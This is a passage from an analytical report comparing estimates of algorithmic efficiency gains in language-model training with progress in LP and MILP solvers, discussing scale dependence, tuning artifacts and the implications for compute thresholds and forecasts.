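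But the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas individual training runs gave 2.7 for the same comparison, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the path from the LSTM, individual runs gave 5.9 instead of 7.9.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for language models before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. A Transformer can refer directly to every earlier token in its window.

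To test whether the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of 16 sizes, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text dataset, with 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, the Transformer runs used from about 6 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. They set the irreducible error *E* at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results of each design.

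| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient *a* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

With these exponents, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as *C*^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, and of 29 at a lower target loss. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements that separate them save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

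The NanoGPT speedrun also suggests that the gains from small refinements do not depend much on scale. Gundlach found that the contestants' improvements brought similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones for the smaller model.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Advice about this choice changed in 2022, and the benefit of following the new advice also depends on scale.

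The older advice comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was Jared Kaplan. Under Kaplan scaling, parameters grow as *C*^0.73, where *C* is training compute, so 100 times more compute means 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found instead that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, or tenfold each in this case. Its test model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

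Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, and mostly studied small models, where embeddings make up a large share of the total. According to figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's method leaves out 94% of the parameters in a model with 5.2 million but only 8% in one with 902 million.

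Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling instead of measuring it. They used the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to predict a model's loss under each rule. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a large training run in 2023, Kaplan scaling gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.22. Chinchilla scaling gives about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.12. Chinchilla scaling could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

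Their formula gives these gains at other scales:

| Compute under Kaplan scaling | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules recommend nearly the same balance at around 10^19 FLOP, so the choice between them makes almost no difference there. A team working at that scale would have had little chance of noticing the old rule's mistake. The 10^24 figure assumes that a developer would have followed the old rule up to that scale without noticing a problem, which is unlikely.

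### Reconstructing a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and multiplied the gains.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the factors multiply. The total gain of 3,360-fold is about 3.53 powers of ten, and the two scale-dependent changes together contribute 3.12 of those, or 88%. The total works out to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times as large.

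The team estimates that the total efficiency gain for small models is below 100-fold. It multiplies the measured 7.9 by rough estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. The product is about 76.

But the total of 3,360 leaves out datasets and tokenizers, which the total of 76 includes. On a more comparable basis, the team estimates a gain of only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain hardware would make in ten years if it doubled every two years. Adding the same allowances for datasets and tokenizers to 3,360 would raise it to about 16,000, much closer to the 22,000-fold estimate. Those allowances are uncertain, though, and the gain from better data may change with scale.

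Gundlach and colleagues have revised the paper, so older commentary gives different totals for the gain. The current version gives 3,360, while their earlier abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 6,930. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, quotes 21,400, along with 155 for compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. In all versions, most of the gain depends on scale.

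### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

A gain that grows with compute can make one old invention look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of the training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, efficiency measured against LSTMs rises another tenfold over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though the method hasn't changed.

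Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. For the same models, the gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

An annual rate of progress therefore needs a stated baseline and amount of compute. The gain over LSTMs grows because training budgets grow, so that growth is misleading as a guide to what a developer with a fixed budget could achieve. But comparing with LSTMs is the right way to estimate how much harder today's largest models would have been to train with the methods of 2012.

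The baseline also has to reflect how developers actually trained their models. The estimate of the Chinchilla gain assumes that earlier developers followed Kaplan scaling, but Gundlach notes that some may have trained much less efficiently. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, although the model would have learned more per operation from new text.

### Extrapolating from models under 30 million parameters

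The largest uncertainty in the 3,360-fold total comes from extrapolating small experiments to much larger runs. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 65,000 times larger than the team's largest Transformer run. Even the 29-fold gain over LSTMs appears to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach that point, but training 20.5 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes only about 10^17.

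Over such a distance, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held no measured result fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range is less informative because it includes curves that don't match the experiments.

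The fits are very close, with margins of error of no more than 0.001 on each exponent. Those margins reflect only how well a straight line on a logarithmic plot matches the team's own runs. Another dataset, another way of tuning the models or much larger runs could give a different slope. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reports Transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a spread half as large as the gap between the modern Transformer and the LSTM. Comparing both designs on the same data removes some of this variation, but it can't show that the gap stays the same at larger scales.

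The choice of LSTM matters too. The team used a generic one-layer model of a kind available in 2012. Two layers did worse at every size tested, and dropout, a common LSTM technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, also hurt results. These tests make a simple mistake less likely. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and have published little on scaling LSTMs. A similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent.

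A later recurrent design scales much better than the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, reached a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute. The Transformer's gain over xLSTM would therefore be below 1. The factor of 352 applies only to the comparison with the older LSTM, not to every model that processes text one token at a time.

The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens. Current models handle far longer ones, and the value of some components, such as rotary position encoding, probably depends on length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the study omits the methods that made long passages practical, and calls it puzzling that an earlier version of the study could explain almost the entire 22,000-fold gain without them. The current version leaves a 6.5-fold gap, which the omitted methods could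 help explain.

Gundlach found another sign that the paper missed some innovations. At the speedrun's scale, the paper's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the competition's average rate of improvement implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the competition, but Gundlach thinks the paper probably also missed some real improvements.

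### Scale dependence and poor tuning

A method can seem to gain or lose its advantage with scale only because researchers tuned one side of the comparison badly. The best evidence of this comes from optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training.

Developers of new optimizers had often claimed that their methods trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found that many of the claimed gains came from a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training a small model up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times faster for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

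Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, obtained a steady gain of about 1.4 for three of these optimizers, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, according to the model's size. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared. The shrinking gain in the earlier study may therefore reflect its settings at the largest size, although differences between the two experiments make it hard to be sure.

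Small errors in loss also become large errors in estimated compute. Qiu and colleagues note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. If an LSTM's settings became slightly less suitable as the model grew, its fitted exponent would be too low, and the Transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster with scale than it does.

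To guard against this, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for each design and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. To save compute, they ran these tests on only 5% of the text needed for a full run, and the best rate may differ between short and long runs. They also kept the batch size and several other settings fixed. A rerun with full-length tuning at the largest sizes would be a useful check, and it would cost little compared with training a commercial model. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

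### Mixture-of-experts models

In the 3,360-fold total, mixture-of-experts designs count as a constant gain of about 2. The experts are small networks within each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Several studies suggest that this gain also grows with scale, although an early study found the opposite.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models and found that experts helped at every size they tried, but less as the models grew. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this choice caused the decline, because larger models need more text to reach their potential. They varied the amount of text and made the experts smaller and more numerous. According to their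 fitted formula, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and this multiple exceeds 40 for budgets above 10^25 FLOP.

That last figure is a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 130 billion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would have taken less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, even if every parameter had been active for every token.

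Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a smaller gain but tested it more directly. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula that predicted a gain of over 7 times at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

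This test supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale. The evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller models, mostly trained with 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For the design that Tian and colleagues recommend, their formula implies that the gain rises about 1.6-fold with each 100-fold increase in compute. The two figures from Krajewski and colleagues imply a rise of about 1.3-fold. Both gains grow much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, which rises about 3.6-fold with the same increase in compute.

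Forethought argues from these two studies that Gundlach and colleagues understate the share of progress that depends on scale. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 11,800. But the designs in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they do not belong in a total that ends in 2023. The evidence matters more for the comparison with dense Transformers, where progress appeared to be zero because the gain was assumed to be constant. If the gain grows with scale, progress measured against dense Transformers is also positive, though slower than when measured against LSTMs.

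All of these experiments measure pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scales, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success. Nobody has yet measured *f*(*C*) for reinforcement learning. Some methods may lose their value as compute grows. Forethought cites research which found that filtering poor text out of training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

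## Putting the solver and AI figures on one scale

The solver study covers about twenty years and the AI studies cover seven to eleven, so comparing their totals requires converting them to a common period. LP software gained about 12% a year and MILP software about 22%. Estimates for AI training range from about 21% a year, for very small language models, to about 148%. But these rates come from very different kinds of measurement, so the gap between the fields is less certain than it appears.

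### Converting a total gain into a rate

Let *G* be the total gain and *n* the number of years it took. If the gain compounded steadily, then:

annual factor = *G*^(1/*n*)

halving time in months = 12 × *n* × ln 2 / ln *G*

After *t* years at this rate, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of *G*^(*t*/*n*). The halving time is the value of *t* at which this factor equals 2, converted to months. For MILP, the annual factor is 50^(1/20) ≈ 1.22, and the halving time is 12 × 20 × 0.693 / 3.912 ≈ 43 months.

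| Estimate | Total gain | Window | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP software | 9 | About 2001–2020 (20 years) | 1.12 | 76 |
| MILP software | 50 | About 2001–2020 (20 years) | 1.22 | 43 |
| Vision, AlexNet's accuracy | 44 | 2012–2019 (7 years) | 1.72 | 15 |
| Language, high | 22,000 | 2012–2023 (11 years) | 2.48 | 9 |
| Language, revised | 3,360 | 2012–2023 (11 years) | 2.09 | 11 |
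| Language, small scale with allowances | 76 | 2012–2023 (11 years) | 1.48 | 21 |
| Language, small scale as measured | 7.9 | 2012–2023 (11 years) | 1.21 | 44 |

The high estimate for language comes from the 2024 regression on published models. The other three come from Gundlach and colleagues. They measured the 7.9-fold gain on very small models. The 76-fold figure also includes their rough allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenizers. They got the revised estimate by extending their curves to a large 2023 training run.

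The choice of years affects the high estimate most. The 2024 study reported a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, which is 3.0-fold a year, or a halving time of 7.5 months. Gundlach and colleagues assign the same total to 2012–2023 but quote a rate of 2.83-fold a year, which would compound to about 93,000-fold over eleven years. The solver rates depend less on the years chosen. The old MILP solvers date from 2000 and 2002 and the new ones from 2019 and 2020, so the gap could be counted as 18 years instead of 20, but that would raise the MILP rate only from 22% to 24%.

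Converting a gain measured over a very short period to a yearly rate can produce a meaningless number. Hernandez and Brown list a fivefold gain in two months for OpenAI's program that plays the video game Dota, which converts to more than 15,000-fold a year. They warn that a single group's progress on one system is not comparable with a whole field's progress over years. Their figure for machine translation, 61-fold in three years, converts to 3.9-fold a year.

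Whether MILP or vision improved faster depends on which solver study is used. Hernandez and Brown compared their result with Bixby's chain of CPLEX and Gurobi releases, in which MILP speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, slightly faster than vision. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 gives MILP a doubling time almost three times as long as vision's. The factor of 50 is the safer choice because it comes from a study that pools competing products, while Bixby designed and analyzed the tests of his own companies' solvers.

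The last row of the table is almost identical to the MILP row, which is a coincidence because the two measurements have little in common. But the match means that progress in language models looks much faster than progress in solvers mainly because of estimates for data and extrapolations to large training runs, rather than directly measured gains.

### Different tests and different costs

For the MILP row, old and new solvers finished the same 105 instances on the same computer and proved every answer. The vision row comes closest to this standard, because Hernandez and Brown retrained the old and new designs on the same photographs. But it covers one task at one level of accuracy, so it is more like the result for a single solver instance. In Koch and colleagues' test, speedups on single MILP instances ranged from none to about 6,000-fold.

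Nobody ran a comparable test for the high estimate for language models. That estimate comes from models that developers trained for their own purposes, on different data and at different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same text, but only at small scale, so their revised estimate depends on extrapolation.

The endpoint is also different, because a solver stops at a proof, while AI researchers choose a target loss or test score, and the measured gain can depend on that choice.

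The solver and AI figures also measure different kinds of computation. A solver must run again for every new instance, whereas a model is trained once and then run each time it answers a question. A solver's running time is therefore most like the compute needed to run a trained model. Hernandez and Brown measured this for vision models. After five years, a newer design could match AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving time of about 15 months. For ResNet-50's higher accuracy, the number of operations fell tenfold in three and a half years, halving about every 13 months. These rates are close to the one for training, but they are based on very few models.

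For solvers, the closest equivalent to training is the work that goes into each release, including programmers' time and many test runs. No solver speed-up figure includes this work.

The rows also use different units, seconds for the solvers and operations for AI, so only the solver rows include gains from using several processor cores or from faster code. Timing the AI methods on fixed hardware would probably have shown larger gains.

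### Hard problems, new abilities and tuning

Despite these differences, gains in both fields tend to be larger on more demanding work. Between the 1997 and 2002 releases of CPLEX, the average MILP speed-up was 12-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year, but on the hardest instances it was 528-fold, or 3.5-fold a year. For language models, the annual gain is between 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.1-fold at the scale of a large 2023 training run.

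The solver and language-model gains grow for different reasons. Hard MILP instances have huge search trees, so a method that removes branches early has more to remove. The language-model gain grows mostly because Transformers scale better than LSTMs. Selecting hard instances by the old solver's running time can exaggerate the solver gain. The language-model comparison avoids this bias because developers choose the amount of training compute in advance, but nobody has trained LSTMs with the largest amounts, so the gain at that scale hasn't been measured directly.

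In both fields, the most important advances may be ones that a ratio cannot measure. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on the 149 instances that no old solver could finish in a day. Dividing a day by that time gives a factor of 830, or 40% a year instead of 22%, but Koch and colleagues call this calculation misleading. They instead describe how users' expectations changed, from pleasant surprise in 2001 if a solver could handle an arbitrary MILP to unpleasant surprise by 2020 if none could.

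Hernandez and Brown make a similar argument about AI. They count only the savings made after AlexNet first reached its accuracy, and leave out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. They also guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo. They therefore think new capabilities account for more of AI's progress than the efficiency gains they measured. Gundlach and colleagues add that if an old method stops improving before it reaches the target, the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would be enough.

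Tuning to benchmarks can inflate the estimates in both fields. Solver companies tuned their recent releases to MIPLIB, and AI developers can train models to do well on popular tests without improving their real work as much. In its review of software progress, Epoch AI guesses that the AI estimates need only a slight reduction for this, because models do generalize to some extent. In the AlexNet comparison, however, tuning probably made the measured gain too small, because AlexNet's designers had tuned it for the target accuracy while later designers were aiming higher.

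### An AI experiment to match the solver study

In the closest AI equivalent of the solver study, researchers would retrain old recipes alongside new ones. A recipe is everything that determines how a model learns from a given text, including its design, optimizer and settings. The researchers would give every recipe the same text, tokenizer and passage length, and tune each with equal effort. They would train at several scales and report the gain at each. They would separately report any result from a new recipe that the old one never matched, as Koch and colleagues did with unsolved instances.

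The researchers would also have to decide whether to rewrite the old recipes in modern code. SAT solving has a useful precedent. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers from several eras in one style, and Fichte and colleagues ran them on their 2019 computer with the same 200 instances as in their main contest. Knuth's basic version of the 1960s method solved 4 instances, and his version of the method that replaced it in the late 1990s solved 98. The best specialist-built solver using the newer method solved 195. Uniform code helps isolate a change in method, but it leaves out much of what specialists add through engineering and later refinements.

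The cost depends almost entirely on the largest scale tested. Suppose a team tests seven recipes, each with three model sizes and three learning rates, at every tenfold step in compute up to some maximum. Each step then has 63 runs, and all the steps together take about 70 times the compute of one run at the maximum. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

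| Largest run (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 7 × 10^20 | 400 | $800 |
| 10^21 | 7 × 10^22 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| 10^23 | 7 × 10^24 | 4 million | $8 million |
| 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 | 400 million | $800 million |

These estimates are low because small models use a chip less efficiently, and repeating every run with three random seeds would triple the cost. But a team could save a lot on the largest runs. The new recipe needs less compute to match the old one, so only the old recipe has to run at the maximum. One run at 10^25 FLOP, with settings extrapolated from smaller runs, would cost about $11 million. The team could then compare that run's result with a curve drawn from cheaper runs of the new recipe.

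The nearest existing work is the experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. The team combined seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, ranging from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

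| What changed, 2019–2025 | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Text collection | 12 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 (from the annual factor) | 1.57 |

The first row is the best match for the solver study, and its annual factor is again close to MILP's 1.22. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, about three times the joint gain. The team calls the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget, but this does not justify multiplying the compute savings.

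The experiment falls short of the solver study in several ways. It uses only one recipe for each year, whereas the virtual best solver takes the fastest of several products. This matters because the recipe for GPT-NeoX, a later model than GPT-2, scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, even though it had a lower loss on held-out text. The team tuned mainly the learning rate and thinks the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than its error bars show.

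The biggest limitation is that the training runs were small. The largest used about a thousandth of the compute of a large 2023 run and a millionth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The team argues that newer recipes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Its own version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on one text collection. At 10^25 FLOP, a 2019 recipe might fail completely, much as old solvers fail on hard instances. But the team suspects that large models need less careful data filtering than small ones, so the effect of better data might shrink at that scale.

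### How typical are solvers and AI?

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from linear solvers. Two broader surveys help show whether solvers are typical.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for around half of that.

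Taking logarithms makes Koch and colleagues' results comparable with this range, because the gains multiply. On that scale, the software gain for LP was 73% as large as the twentyfold hardware gain, and the software gain for MILP was 131% as large. Grace reports a much faster rate for MILP, a doubling every year, but that figure comes from Bixby's release tests, so it does not independently confirm them.

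Grace warns that the survey probably makes progress look faster than it usually is. People write about fields that are improving quickly, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than equally important ones. The SAT results illustrate the first problem. In competitions from 2007 to 2011, performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, but reviews that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress.

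The survey's section on machine learning is out of date. Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but AI Impacts, a research project that summarizes the survey online, notes that the field later sped up. Grace also cautions that progress can slow by one measure and speed up by another. Going from 90% to 91% accuracy may be worth more to users than going from 30% to 31%.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduced the selection problem by taking its list of algorithms from 57 textbooks. It calculated rates of improvement for 110 families, each consisting of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. It compared the number of steps each algorithm takes in the worst case instead of timing programs, and used the same annual formula as above, subtracting 1 to get a percentage.

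| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The rates for LP and MILP software fall within the range of the medians, so solvers do not look exceptional by this standard.

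The rates rise with problem size for much the same reason that the Transformer's gain rises with compute. For example, between 1977 and 1982 researchers cut the number of steps needed to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of *n* numbers from about *n*^3 to about *n*, a gain of *n*^2. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, that gain is 39% a year for a list of a thousand numbers and 93% a year for a list of a million. All of the improvement came in the first five years, and no further gain of this kind is possible, because a program has to read every number at least once.

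Progress measured by worst-case bounds can also differ greatly from progress measured by timed runs. Sherry and Thompson count no progress when the number of steps an algorithm needs falls but stays exponential, because large instances remain impractical to solve in the worst case. By that rule, the fiftyfold gain in MILP would probably count as zero. LP would show a very large gain, because the standard simplex method can take exponentially many steps and later methods have polynomial bounds, even though simplex was already fast in practice.

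This survey does not cover language models, because training one has no exact answer to reach. Sherry and Thompson also exclude approximate methods and gains from running the same work in parallel. Their 110 families are therefore no basis for judging whether a doubling of training efficiency every year is unusual.

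## Whether past rates of efficiency gain can be projected forward

A compute threshold can stay in force for years, so anyone who sets or defends one needs to forecast how fast training methods will improve. Past rates are an unreliable basis for that forecast because progress could slow if good ideas run out or training runs stop growing, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. For the next two years, reasonable low, central and high estimates of the rate are twofold, tenfold and 50-fold a year.

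### Diminishing returns in solvers

Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns from both hardware and software. New processors mostly add cores, which let a solver work on more nodes at once, but most new MILP methods reduce the number of nodes. The extra cores help little on an instance that needs only one node. The team also observed that each new software idea helps a smaller share of instances.

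Suppose a new method solves some instances ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The geometric mean speed-up is 10^0.1, or about 1.26, if the method helps 10% of the test set, but only about 1.02 if it helps 1%. To keep up the MILP average of 22% a year, researchers would need about nine methods every year that each help 1% of instances, with each helping different instances.

CPLEX releases show how badly a projection can fail. MILP solving became about 12 times faster between the 1997 and 2002 releases. At that rate, the next ten years would have brought a gain of about 144-fold, but Achterberg and Wunderling measured 4.71-fold. Timeouts make that figure too low, and the two studies used different test sets. Even so, the earlier period included the 1998 release, which drew on a backlog of old research that developers could use only once.

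Solver progress continued, however. Koch and colleagues wrote that every release still brought significant improvements, while hardware gains had mostly stopped. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the progress as the sum of many small improvements over decades, with no single technique explaining the total. That history supports a forecast of continued gains, but it is little help in predicting their size over any particular two years.

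Solver methods often exploit structure that only some problem instances have, whereas a better training method usually helps most models of the same type. Diminishing returns in AI would therefore more likely appear as smaller gains from each idea, or as more effort needed to find the next one.

### How much of the AI gain came from growing compute

AI progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, a cause with no close equivalent in solvers. The largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found grow with training compute, so some of the past improvement came from using the same methods in larger runs.

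Forethought used an earlier version of these results to estimate how much the rate of efficiency gain depends on growth in compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the historical growth in compute, but about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The slower rate comes from spreading a 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the same gain would be only about 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain also comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers cannot make again.

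In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would drive ever faster progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters often divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, such as labor, and predict an explosion if the ratio is high enough. If larger training runs inflated the efficiency figure, the ratio would be too high. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's newsletter that this matters much less for the estimates AI companies probably make themselves (Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

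Davidson replies that extra compute inflates a method's gain only if it is added between the method's discovery and its measurement. A company that compares this year's methods with last year's doesn't count the Transformer's gain again every time its training runs grow.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the measured gain is about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a second model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If matching this second model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

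On a log scale, the larger run accounts for about a quarter of the measured gain in this example, compared with about half in Forethought's calculation. Measuring more often would reduce the share further. If compute grows threefold a year, it grows only about 1.4-fold in four months, so there is less extra compute to increase a new method's advantage.

The logic is sound, but Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. His argument also doesn't justify estimates that compare methods across a decade, such as the 22,000-fold figure. It doesn't show whether researchers would keep finding new methods as quickly if training runs stopped growing.

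Forethought's essay argues that scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. In its account, each level of compute has its own pool of possible improvements. Scale-dependent methods have a bigger advantage in larger experiments, so even a crude version of one can beat a well-tuned older method. Researchers who stay at one scale don't get this growing advantage and gradually use up the pool, which is a reason to forecast slower progress.

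But if each scale of training run has its own pool of methods to discover, past discoveries are a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next scale. Research on runs of 10^32 FLOP might turn up many methods that nobody could have found at 10^27, even if total compute stopped growing at that point. Forethought supports this possibility mainly with general arguments. One is that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet humans can do calculations that no other primate can. Nobody has measured how many methods larger runs will make available. Runs will not grow 100,000-fold in two years, so this possibility matters more for longer forecasts.

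Forethought also argues that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than a threefold annual gain would imply, because developers could not reach the scales at which the best methods help most. It also concludes that letting runs grow while trying to hold back better methods would probably fail, because the advantages of those methods would become more obvious as runs grew.

### The compute needed to find new methods

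A limit on compute could also slow progress by restricting experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. All 36 contributed to Meta's Llama 3 or to DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail.

For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total operations used to train all the models that the original paper's researchers had trained. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, because some innovations need many chips but very little training. These are some of the results.

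| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW | Adjusts a model's parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | Lets a model refer to all earlier tokens | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
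| FlashAttention | Reduces the time a chip waits for memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory load among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

All the models in the original Transformer paper, including those for its ablations, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. California's threshold for a single model is 2.5 million times higher.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. A cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap on hardware equal to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. These caps are far stricter than the laws now in force, which attach duties to large models but do not limit experiments.

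The estimate may overcount the innovations that a real cap would have blocked, because researchers under a cap would have planned their experiments more carefully or run their chips for longer. But it may undercount them, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and other teams often did the large-scale tests later. Barnett also had no data on methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and did not study post-training.

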